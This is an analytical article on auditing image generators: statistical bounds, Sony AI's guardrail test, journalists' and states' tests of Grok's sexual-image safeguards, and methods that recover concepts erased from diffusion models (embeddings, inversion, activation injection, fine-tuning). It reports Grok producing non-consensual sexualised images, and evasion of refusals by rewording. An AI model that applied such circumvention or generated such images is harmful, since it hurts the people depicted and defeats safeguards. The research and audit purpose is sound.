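The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They didn't study users who adapt their prompts, so the method extends random sampling to larger numbers of requests but doesn't address deliberate searches for prompts that produce prohibited output.

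Jones and colleagues worked only with language models, and no published work appears to apply their method to image generators. If every picture in a test is clean, the estimated $p$ is zero for every prompt, every score is minus infinity, and the method has no line to fit. In most of their experiments, they avoided this by using the probability the language model assigned to particular words, which can be tiny without being zero. A closed image service doesn't disclose anything comparable. They also tried estimating $p$ from repeated outputs, at least 100 per prompt, which would mean at least 100,000 pictures for 1,000 image prompts.

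Other methods have similar requirements. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Its method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs common, then reweights the results to match the original model. An outsider can't do that to a closed generator. For images, Zhu validated a related method on a toy diffusion model simple enough that the true answer could be calculated. The method estimated a probability of about 3 in a billion for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. It also needs the model's weights, and Zhu hasn't shown that it is accurate at such low rates on a full-size generator.

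*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) is closer to what an outsider could use, because it needs only prompts and outputs. It approaches a rare event in stages and multiplies their probabilities to estimate how often the event occurs. Suppose there were five increasing levels of resemblance to Olvane's work, and one picture in ten reached the first level, one in ten of those reached the second, and so on. The rate at the top level would be 1 in 100,000, and the tester would not have needed 300,000 pictures. But the method depends on a detector whose score rises steadily as pictures get closer to the concept, and a refusal has no such score.

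### Cost, speed and account limits

With direct sampling, the cost of proving a low bound is mainly the cost of the images. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare costs 30 dollars per million tokens of image output, the same as GPT Image 2. *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high* (Joe, 2026) gives OpenAI's list prices for GPT Image 2 as 0.6 cents for a low-quality image, 5.3 cents for medium and 21.1 cents for high. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, reports that version 2.5 matches those prices at the lowest and highest settings. OpenAI warns that its calculator for GPT Image 2 doesn't estimate token use for 2.5, so a tester should check the price on a small batch first.

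Rate limits determine how long the test takes. OpenAI's *What are the rate limits for Image Generation?* explains that they depend on the model and the account's usage tier. According to WaveSpeed, a vendor of AI services, GPT Image 2 allowed 5 images a minute on the lowest tier and 250 on the highest, which required $1,000 in past spending and an account at least 30 days old. Later models may have different limits.

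| Clean images | 95% upper bound | Cost at low quality (US dollars) | Cost at high quality (US dollars) | Time at 5 a minute | Time at 250 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18 | 633 | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 180 | 6,330 | 4 days | 2 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,800 | 63,300 | 6 weeks | 20 hours |

So an ordinary customer can afford a bound of 0.1%, and a newspaper or university could pay for 0.01%. On the lowest tier, the largest test would take most of the 57 days between the launches of versions 2.5 and 2.6. The low-quality setting is much cheaper, but its pictures may lack the brushwork that Olvane's dealers would look for, and a bound found with it applies only to that setting.

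Paying people to check the pictures can cost more than generating them. At ten seconds each, 300,000 pictures would take one person 833 hours. If people looked only at the 1% or so that a detector flagged, checking would take about eight hours, plus the time to check a random sample of the rest for pictures the detector missed.

OpenAI may suspend the account before the test is finished, because thousands of requests for forbidden pictures look like abuse and OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing. It may also require an organisation to verify its identity before using the GPT Image models, and developers can attach an identifier for each end user, which OpenAI says helps it monitor and detect abuse. If the account were suspended after 1,100 of 3,000 planned requests, the tester would have to report a bound of 0.27% instead of 0.1%. The service might also treat an account differently after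 many blocked requests, and the later results would then show how it handles a suspect user.

### Reporting a clean result

A report of a clean result has to state the version, the prompts, the number of refusals, the detector's miss rate and the bound. With invented figures for Olvane, it could read:

> "Between 12 and 14 October 2026, we sent the GPT-Image-2.5 Flare API (snapshot of 8 September, standard filtering) 3,000 different prompts, drawn at random from the attached list of requests naming Marit Olvane. It refused 1,900 and returned one image for each of the other 1,100. The detector found her style in none of them. If the detector catches 80% of imitations, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 800 requests on this list would return an imitation. We cannot say how often other prompts would succeed, whether a determined user could find one that works, or whether the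 generator could produce the style without its filters."

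## Testing deployed generators from outside

The main published tests of closed services found many of the images they were looking for, so the upper bound used when a test finds none hardly matters to them. It is harder to work out which product, request and safeguard each reported rate describes. Researchers at Sony AI sent one set of prompts to fourteen generators in March 2026. Journalists, nonprofits and state investigators have tested a single service, the chatbot Grok, since its developer announced new limits on sexual images in January 2026.

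### Sony AI's fourteen generators

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 14 generators refused requests for 201 well-known subjects, and how often recognisable versions appeared in the pictures they returned. The subjects fell into five categories: celebrities, cartoon and manga characters, superheroes and villains, video-game characters, and company logos. The team reached the eleven closed generators through APIs and ran the three open ones on its own machines.

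Each entry had nine prompts, for a total of 1,809. Three prompts named the entry, and two of those also described it. The other six described the entry without naming it, using a list of keywords, about 30 words or about 60 words. A language model wrote the descriptions. The team asked each generator for two pictures per prompt, unless it refused the prompt.

Every attempt ended in a refusal, a picture with something recognisable in it, or a picture with nothing recognisable in it. The team identified refusals by the API's error codes and used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check the pictures. The model was not given the prompt or the name. The table gives each outcome as a share of all attempts, with the last column calculated from the other two.

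| Generator | Refused | Recognisable character, celebrity or logo | Picture without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 71% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% | 50% |
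| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 46% |
| Stable Image Core (Stability AI) | 1% | 42% | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, through the API (Stability AI) | 1% | 41% | 58% |
| Stable Image Ultra (Stability AI) | 1% | 38% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| PixArt-Sigma (open) | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Flux.1-dev (open) | 0% | 34% | 66% |

Every closed service refused some requests, but every generator still returned recognisable material in more than 10% of attempts. The test would contradict a claim by any of the five companies behind the closed services that its service never produces such material, if the detector was right about at least one of that service's pictures.

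A tester who looked only at refusal rates would have misjudged DALL·E 3. It refused about a third as many prompts as Gen-4 Image, yet the two produced recognisable material at nearly the same rate. Most of DALL·E 3's attempts produced pictures with nothing recognisable in them, and OpenAI's prompt rewriting could explain many of these.

The open generators had no filter and refused nothing, but more than half of their attempts still contained nothing recognisable, often because a description was too vague. Without that baseline, a tester might credit a closed service's safeguards for all of its pictures with nothing recognisable in them.

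### Names, descriptions and logos

Averaged over all the generators, about half the named requests produced something recognisable, compared with 27% to 28% of the described ones. The services refused 7% to 8% of the described requests and, judging from the published averages, about 21% of the named ones.

Amazon's two generators and Runway's were much stricter about names, refusing about 80% of named requests and nearly all of those for anything other than a logo. With these three, named and described requests produced recognisable material at similar rates. Hoag and colleagues suggest that such services combine a blocklist of names with a classifier that checks the finished picture.

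Longer descriptions can also lead to more refusals. Titan Image G2 refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones. If a service treated artists' styles this way, a tester who added detail about Marit Olvane's harbours would be refused more often but would get closer imitations on some of the other attempts.

The services also differed in which categories they protected. The three strict services refused 1% to 2% of requests for logos and roughly 30% to 70% in each of the other categories. DALL·E 3, by contrast, refused logos most often, at 24%. Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than 5% of requests only for superheroes and villains. A service's overall refusal rate therefore depends on the mix of categories in the test, and a high refusal rate for superheroes is not evidence that the service protects painters.

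The closed services seldom refused prompts describing celebrities, but the pictures seldom showed them. The report offers several possible reasons, including vague descriptions, training data without celebrities, unlearning, and filters that alter faces. It also tested open generators with no filters. From 30-word descriptions, Flux and PixArt-Sigma produced a recognisable celebrity 1% of the time and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 15%, while the closed services ranged from 2% to 20%. Since the closed services produced celebrities no less often than the open generators, vague descriptions are enough to explain their low rates, and these results give no reason to think that anyone removed the faces.

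Refusals were only 1.2 times as common for the more famous entries. Recognisable pictures were 1.7 times as common for them, though part of that gap may come from the detector, which is more likely to identify a famous character. The less famous entries weren't very obscure, since a small language model had supplied their names. A little-known painter such as Olvane would be more obscure than almost anything on the list.

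### How far to trust the rates

The detector is the weakest part of the design. It correctly classified 67.7% of 14,809 human-labelled images. Its F1 score, which balances the share of real cases caught against the share of flags that are correct, was 71.3%. Given the number of images of each kind, these figures imply that it caught about 86% of the real cases and wrongly flagged about 48% of the other images.

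The 48% false-alarm rate, which is high enough to make the whole table worthless, can't apply to every kind of picture. Flux returned a picture for every short description of a celebrity, and the detector flagged only 1% of them, so the false-alarm rate for those pictures was at most 1%. The labelled images were probably harder. Many of the negative ones were failed attempts at the same characters, and some may have shown a different character or logo that the detector correctly flagged. People didn't label the pictures from the main test, so the detector's error rate on them is unknown, and comparisons between services are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

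The report prints galleries of some of the pictures, which readers can check by eye. According to the detector, the Apple logo appeared in 34 of 56 attempts, Wonder Woman in 40 and the actor Daniel Craig in 19. The pictures and counts leave little doubt that several services produce recognisable material. But the galleries don't name the generators, so readers can't use them to confirm the result for any particular service.

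The refusals are also hard to interpret. An API's code for moderated content didn't show whether the service had blocked the prompt or the finished picture, or which rule it had applied. Nano Banana had no such code, so the team counted its "unknown" errors instead. The prompts also included each character's category and origin, which may have made refusals more likely.

Small differences in the table mean little, because nine prompts about the same character are unlikely to give independent results. If the correlation between those results were 0.5, the 1,809 prompts would carry as much information as about 360 independent ones, and a rate near 40% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The gap between Imagen 3 and Nano Banana is several times smaller than that margin, though the gap between Imagen 4 and Nova Canvas is far larger.

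The rates also apply only to the services as they were in March 2026. OpenAI published its card for Images 2.0 a month later, so the test does not cover that generator or its successors.

Sony AI's test didn't cover artists' styles, and the research literature doesn't appear to contain a comparable audit for living artists on current services. The pastiche studies by Dinu and colleagues relied on uploaded works and didn't test requests by name. Someone could adapt Sony AI's design by replacing the characters with living painters. Counting refusals and ordinary pictures separately would suit OpenAI's promise about artists, and the open generators would again provide a baseline. The detector would need replacing, because a model can't recognise imitations of a painter's work without examples of that work.

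### What X promised about Grok

Grok is a chatbot developed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. People can use Grok through its public account on the social network X, where anyone can see the replies, or privately through a website, an app or X. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Virginia's attorney general, who says that Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025. Users were soon asking it to undress women in photographs.

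The first restriction was a paywall, introduced on 9 January, when Grok's public account began telling users on X that they needed a subscription to make or edit images. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone app, which "operates separately from the social network", still let people generate images without a subscription.

X's safety team announced further measures on 14 January, which Kapoor (2026) quotes in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The team said the public Grok account would no longer let anyone edit pictures of real people in bikinis or other revealing clothes. It also promised to stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "via the Grok account and in Grok in X", but only where such images are illegal.

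These are narrow claims about refusal. The first covers edits by the public account, and the second covers X in some countries. Neither mentions Grok's website or app or says that the generator lost any ability. Press coverage made the promise sound wider. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported in its text that the changes applied to all users on X, but its headline alone suggested that they applied everywhere.

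### On X and off it

AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, had already measured what the public account was producing. In its sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, around half showed people in minimal clothing. The nonprofit's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), published on 20 January, reports that the share had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

A fall that large is good evidence that something changed on the public account. It is weaker evidence that the measures announced on 14 January caused the change, because the second count covers that day and the day before. The paywall was already in place, and it could have changed who asked for pictures and what they wanted.

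AI Forensics found that people could use Grok's website and app to make far more explicit images than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that the nonprofit analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found nudity or sexual activity in an "overwhelming" majority. That proportion depends on what people chose to ask for, so it doesn't measure how often such requests succeed. Desmarais also doesn't report when the users made the images, so some may date from before the announcement.

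When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, it replied that xAI had blocked such images and that users couldn't reliably generate them. A language model can produce that reply whether or not the filters work, so a tester should record it only as a refusal of that request, not as evidence that other requests would be blocked.

The New York Times (2026) found that Grok on X largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis after the announcement, but still made images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Whether those images break the promise depends on what counts as "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The newspaper also confirmed that the restrictions didn't apply to the app or website.

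Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes the most direct test. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok produced a sexualised image in 45 of 55 cases between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

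| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised image returned | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |
| No such image | 10 | 14 |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that they would use the picture to degrade someone. These warnings make it hard to dismiss the results as misunderstandings, and a filter that checked for consent would have found the information it needed in the request.

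Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower second rate came from a new model, a new policy or randomness. If nothing had changed and every request were independent, chance would produce a gap that large at least 10% of the time. Some requests followed others in the same conversation, which makes the evidence even weaker. The reporters would have needed about 140 requests in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%. The second batch also came five days after Reuters first asked for comment, so the company had notice that someone was testing the service.

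Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no response, a generic error or a picture of a different, apparently invented person. These pictures resemble the substitutions that OpenAI reports for its products, and a tester who counted only written refusals would have missed them.

Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images, usually with a warning about consent. This shows that other developers' existing safeguards could recognise the requests as forbidden, but not that the underlying generators were unable to make the pictures. Reuters doesn't say how many requests each service received, so nobody can calculate an upper bound on their failure rates.

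The reporters didn't ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, which American law might cover, so their test doesn't show how it would have responded to such requests.

### Why the public account and the chatbot differed

The Reuters results are compatible with X's January promise. X had promised limits on its public account, and Reuters agreed that the account was no longer producing images in the same volume. The 45 pictures came from the chatbot. They disprove the broad claim that Grok had stopped making sexualised images of real people, but they contradict X's second promise only if a reporter used Grok within X in a place where the image was illegal. The article doesn't say how each reporter accessed Grok.

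If xAI had removed the ability to make these pictures from a generator that all its products shared, the app and website would have lost it too. Both could still make them, so either the products used different generators or the public account had restrictions that the others lacked. The announcement names particular places where the limits apply, which better fits restrictions around the generator.

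A tester can use this comparison on other services. Suppose ChatGPT refused all requests for images in Olvane's style, but an app built on the same OpenAI generator produced them. The tester would have good evidence, without seeing any weights, that ChatGPT was suppressing a style the generator could still produce. If both products refused, the tester could not tell whether they shared a filter or the generator had lost the ability to produce her style.

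### Checks later in the year

The later checks had similar results, but most were less systematic. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) summarises a June investigation by the technology magazine WIRED, which found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos on Grok, some of them photorealistic, that showed celebrities and at least one politician. An image found online shows that the service made it at some point, but not that its current safeguards would allow it. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it, which is a good reason for a tester to save the original files before contacting a developer.

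According to the same article, Canada's privacy commissioner preliminarily found that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in adequate safeguards from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked. This is a weaker statement than a finding that they had failed, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised* reports that Virginia's investigators used a test account and found inconsistent blocking. Grok would refuse an edit, then make a substantially similar one when the request was reworded. The complaint also alleges that Grok gave advice on avoiding its own filters. The courts have yet to judge these allegations. The report doesn't give the number of attempts, so there is no rate to compare with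 Reuters' figures.

Virginia also claims that the January statement misled people because users could still make such images in the app and on the website, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. Rankin reports that the company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In that response, the company doesn't dispute that its safeguards had let the images through.

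### Which design to copy

Sony AI and Reuters chose their own requests, so their rates show how a service responds to those particular requests. AI Forensics instead sampled what people had made with the service. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), another nonprofit, did the same with a better-defined sample. According to IBTimes UK, it drew 20,000 posts at random from the 4,621,335 posts with images that Grok's account published between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that the account had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images, equal to roughly 65% of the 4.6 million posts.

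Random sampling lets anyone calculate an estimate's uncertainty. In their sample, the researchers found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and they scaled that count up to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Random sampling can't reduce errors in judging apparent age, and the study couldn't establish whether the people shown had consented or whether the original photographs were already sexualised.

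| | Sony AI | Reuters | AI Forensics and CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Fixed list of 201 entries, nine prompts each | Requests written by reporters | Images that users had already made |
| Controls | Three open generators | Three rival services | AI Forensics compared two dates |
| Can someone repeat it? | Largely, while the same versions remain available | Only roughly, since the photographs are private | Only with access to the same posts or an archive |
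| What readers can inspect | Prompt templates, settings, detector instructions and rates | Totals and a few examples | Sampling dates, totals and stated limits |

Sony AI's design is the best of these for comparing services. It sends every service the same prompts and uses open generators to measure how often a request fails without any filter. Sony AI also disclosed its method, so another laboratory could rerun the test after a new release. An independent rerun would be more valuable because Sony owns film and game characters and has an interest in the results.

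Reuters' approach is better suited to testing a specific promise about real people. The reporters could consent to the use of their own photographs and judge the results without an automated detector. The same method could show whether a safeguard was improving from month to month if it used a fixed set of requests, a larger sample and a record of the product used each time.

Sampling public posts catches uses that a tester might never think of, but it only works where users publish their images. The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X* explains that X restricts access to comprehensive data, which left outsiders with spot checks. An archive helps, as when CCDH shared more than 4 million links with the Canadian Center for Child Protection, which then found 65 cases of Grok creating sexualised or exploitative images of children before X halted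 the account. Sampling public posts would miss private conversations in the app, where the January limits didn't apply.

### A Grok that is "no longer capable"

In January, a group of American attorneys general sent xAI a letter that, according to the Illinois Attorney General, demanded to know how the company would ensure that Grok was "no longer capable of producing" nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. None of the designs above could verify that. Stronger filters might satisfy the demand if "Grok" means the service, but if it means the generator, xAI would have to claim that it had removed the capability from the generator itself.

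An outside tester could refute that claim with one authentic picture and track how often the service returned such pictures after each update. If every product refused all 98 of Reuters' requests in a new test, the people in the photographs would be better off, but the tester could not tell from the refusals whether xAI had changed the generator or extended the public account's restrictions to the app.

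## What tests with full access found in open diffusion models

Researchers can test a removal claim much more directly on an open generator than on a closed one, because they have its weights and can compare it with a copy from before the edit. In four studies from 2023 to 2026, researchers tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, that had a concept erased. They first checked what each version produced when a prompt named the concept, then tried to bring the concept back in other ways. The recovery rate, meaning the share of test images in which an erased concept reappears, ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the erasure method, the concept and how much the test supplied to the model.

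### How developers erase a concept

One approach is to fine-tune the generator away from the concept. All four studies tested a method of this kind called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, give its training target, which in the notation used earlier is

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big]$$

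Here $c$ is the encoding of the concept's name, such as "Marit Olvane". The original network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in an unfinished picture $z_t$ twice, once with the name and once without text. The difference in the brackets is the effect of the name and points towards her style. The edited network $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ learns to shift its estimate in the opposite direction, and $\eta$ sets how far.

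Suppose that for one number in the latent, the original estimate is 0.2 without text and 0.5 with Olvane's name. The name adds 0.3, so with $\eta = 1$ the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. After enough training, a request for an Olvane steers the picture away from her style.

This objective sets a target only for the input $c$. The edit also affects the output for other inputs, because they pass through the same weights, but the formula doesn't require the network to avoid Olvane's style when one of those inputs would produce it.

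Shi and colleagues compared the model's weights before and after editing with each of the two versions of ESD. They found that ESD-x had changed only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, and ESD-u had changed only other layers. Other fine-tuning methods teach the model to produce a substitute. Selective Amnesia, for example, replaced pictures of two film stars with pictures of clowns or middle-aged people, and nudity with pictures of people wearing clothes.

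A closed-form edit changes the weights by direct calculation instead of training. The cross-attention layers multiply the text encoding by matrices to determine what each word contributes to the picture. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) solves for new matrices that make "Marit Olvane" contribute roughly what a harmless phrase such as "a painter" would. The same calculation changes the contributions of a chosen list of other words as little as possible.

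Developers can also suppress a concept at run time. At each step, Stable Diffusion normally compares its noise estimates with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. A negative prompt replaces the second estimate with one for the unwanted concept, so the exaggeration also pushes the picture away from that concept. Safe Latent Diffusion is a more elaborate version that varies the strength of the push according to the step and how close the request comes to the unwanted concept. Anyone who runs the model can switch either method off.

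Researchers have also begun erasing concepts from autoregressive generators, but all the results below come from diffusion models.

### Asking by name

Some erased models still draw the erased concept even when no one tries to get around the erasure. Shi and colleagues checked six erasure methods on 13 concepts, with 200 requests for each combination. In 21% of the 15,600 cases, the original model drew the concept properly and the erased model still drew it.

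Most of these failures came from a few methods. SPEED, another method that edits attention weights, still drew seven of the 13 concepts in 54% to 92% of the cases where the original model had drawn them properly. These rates were too high for Shi and colleagues to test recovery on those seven. SDErasure still produced nudity in 64% of the cases where the original model had done so properly, although its developers also describe a broader edit for explicit content than the one tested.

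*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures with ten everyday subjects, such as aeroplanes, dogs and ships. The original model produced the named subject in 96.1% of images. The rate was 26.5% after erasure with ESD, 18.5% with UCE and 15.0% with Receler, a method whose training includes attempts to defeat it. Cars were the hardest to erase, with rates between 44% and 59%.

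Automated searches for other wording raised the rate to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE, but left Receler at about 15%.

Lu and colleagues tried a test that supplies no new information about the concept. They kept the ordinary prompt and added random noise after each step of generation, so that generation could move further from the path set by the edit. They repeated this with different settings and kept the image closest to the erased concept. For ESD-u, the concept appeared in 27.7% of these selected images, compared with 1.0% of images generated normally.

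Part of that increase comes from selection, because Lu and colleagues tried seven noise levels and chose the best image. If an ordinary image shows the concept 1% of the time, the best of seven independent images would show it about 7% of the time. The 27.7% for ESD-u is well above that. For UCE, the ordinary rate was 4.4%, so the best of seven would reach 27% even if the noise had no effect. The reported 21.9% is therefore no evidence that the noise raised the rate.

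Shi and colleagues later repeated the noise test, counting only one image per request and using only requests for which the erased model had failed to draw the concept. The average recovery rate was 4% overall, 9% for objects and zero for artists' styles.

### Learned embeddings

In the next group of tests, the tester obtains a learned embedding by running the usual optimisation on the erased model with pictures of the concept, then supplies that embedding to the model.

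In 2023, Pham and colleagues used learned embeddings to test seven erasure methods, which they believed were all that existed for Stable Diffusion at the time. For artists' styles, they asked 50 people to compare generated pictures with five real works and rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the style was the same. The styles included those of Van Gogh and the contemporary artists Tyler Edlin and Kelly McKernan. On the erased models, pictures requested by the artist's name scored 1.31 on average, and those made with the learned embeddings scored 3.7.

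Embeddings also recovered erased objects and faces. Averaged over the seven methods, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of images requested by name and 57.9% of images made with an embedding. The rate for the original model was 77.9%. For the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the rate rose from 8% with names to about two thirds with embeddings.

Pham and colleagues concluded that learned embeddings could fully circumvent all seven methods, but their results include exceptions. After a method called Forget-Me-Not had erased churches and English springer spaniels, the classifier recognised neither in any of the images made with an embedding. The standard search also failed against both run-time methods until Pham and colleagues adapted it. A search may therefore fail because it doesn't suit the method, even if the model can still produce the erased concept.

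The later studies found large differences between methods. Weng and colleagues' learned embeddings brought the subject back in 91.1% of images for ESD, 90.4% for UCE and 56.0% for Receler. Lu and colleagues found recovery rates of 71.2% for UCE and 0.6% for gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely.

Gradient ascent damaged unrelated concepts much more than UCE did. When Lu and colleagues prompted for such concepts, classifiers recognised them in 52.2% of images after gradient ascent and 75.0% after UCE. A developer of a commercial generator would have a strong reason to prefer UCE because it handles ordinary requests better, but it also leaves the erased concept much easier to recover.

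Weng and colleagues also tested what they call black-box access, in which the tester learns the embedding on the original model and then uses it on the erased one. Recovery fell to 41.2% for ESD, 35.7% for UCE and 12.4% for Receler. Small changes to the example pictures raised it to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE. A customer of a closed service has less access than this, because the tester needs an unedited model of the same design and has to give the erased model an embedding, which a text box doesn't accept.

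### Starting from a picture

Other tests start the erased model from noise chosen to lead back to an existing picture, instead of from a random sample. Someone with the weights can find this noise by running a diffusion model's steps in reverse on the picture, which is called inversion.

Inversion worked against every erasure method Weng and colleagues tried. With an empty prompt, the recovery rate was 92.9% for ESD, 94.9% for UCE and 94.4% for Receler, so Receler's resistance to embeddings gave it no advantage here. Naming the erased subject lowered the rate, though it stayed above 50%. The edits may mainly affect the model's response to the name, which would explain the difference, because an empty prompt gives them little to act on.

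When Weng and colleagues calculated the starting noise on the original model instead, the rates with an empty prompt were 57.3% for ESD, 95.2% for UCE and 79.0% for Receler.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues had already found in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) that erased models produced high-quality pictures of the erased concept when given suitable starting noise. The models did not need unusual noise to do this. The noise's likelihood overlapped with that of starting noise for pictures of other subjects, and many different noise samples could lead to the same erased concept. But a model that can rebuild almost any picture from the noise obtained by inverting it would also pass this test, even for a subject it had never learned.

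Another result from Weng and colleagues suggests that the starting noise contains much of the information about the erased subject. They built a defence that finds the part of the unfinished picture associated with that subject and replaces it with fresh noise. Recovery after inversion with an empty prompt fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. In many cases, the erased model did not redraw the subject once this information was removed. But the empty prompt didn't mention the subject, so this doesn't establish that the model couldn't draw it.

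Lu and colleagues supplied less of the picture. They ran the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then had the erased model finish the image. The table compares this test with their others by the share of images in which classifiers recognised the erased concept, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. The last column shows the share of unrelated concepts the model could still draw.

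| Erasure method | By name | Added noise, best image | Learned embedding | Original ran 5 steps | Original ran 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
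| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

These models differ little when tested only by name, but the other tests separate them clearly. No single test is enough. For example, STEREO, which combines a search for prompts that defeat the edit with further training, seemed to have removed almost all of the target content until the original model ran the first ten steps of generation.

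Lu and colleagues also masked part of a picture and asked each model to fill the gap. Classifiers recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results from erased models, compared with 77.7% for the original model. However, the classifiers saw the whole picture, so they could have recognised the concept from the unmasked part. On the filled area alone, every erased model scored lower than the original, and STEREO scored lowest.

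### Fine-tuning and generators trained without art

Brief fine-tuning can also bring an erased concept back, but it supplies more than an embedding does because it changes the model's weights. Pham and colleagues deliberately left it out of their tests because they considered it trivial, since enough examples could teach the model the concept again.

This problem is serious for a painter's style, even in generators trained without art. In *Art-Free Generative Models*, Ren, Materzynska and colleagues (2024) excluded art from a text-to-image model's training data, then trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on a few examples of a chosen artist's style. People judged the resulting pictures comparable to those of models trained on large collections that included art. The team traced the new pictures to both the artist's examples and non-artistic training images.

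Suppose an auditor fine-tunes an erased generator on ten of Olvane's paintings and gets convincing harbours an hour later. The art-free generator could probably have learned to do much the same, so the result doesn't show that her style survived the erasure. The model could already produce boats, water and flat areas of colour, and it learned the rest from the ten paintings.

The speed of learning is more informative, because a generator should relearn a buried style faster than it learns a new one. But the comparison generator has to closely match the one being tested. A generator trained without any art might learn Olvane's style slowly just because it has never seen brushwork of any kind.

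An adapter can also change a model's output more than a learned embedding can, because it alters how the model processes every picture. The art-free results therefore weaken the evidence from fine-tuning more than the evidence from embeddings.

### Injecting activations from the original model

Shi and colleagues developed a test called SAE-Audit, which adds a signal to the erased model's internal activations while it generates an image. The signal comes from the original model's response to the concept. The test doesn't change the prompt or the weights.

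The audit begins with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. The 13 concepts are four objects, four painters' styles, four characters and logos, and nudity. A case counts only if the original model draws the concept when prompted for it but not for the matched prompt, and the erased model fails to draw it. Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough such cases.

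The next step uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues trained these networks only on the original model, then used them to compare both models. They looked for features that responded strongly to the concept in the original model and much less after the edit. They chose ten at each of three places in the network and combined the original model's average responses into a fixed direction $v$. During generation, the audit changes each activation $h$ in those places to

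$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ comes from a separate set of scenes, and the same $v$ applies to every test prompt. The random control assigns the same values to randomly chosen features.

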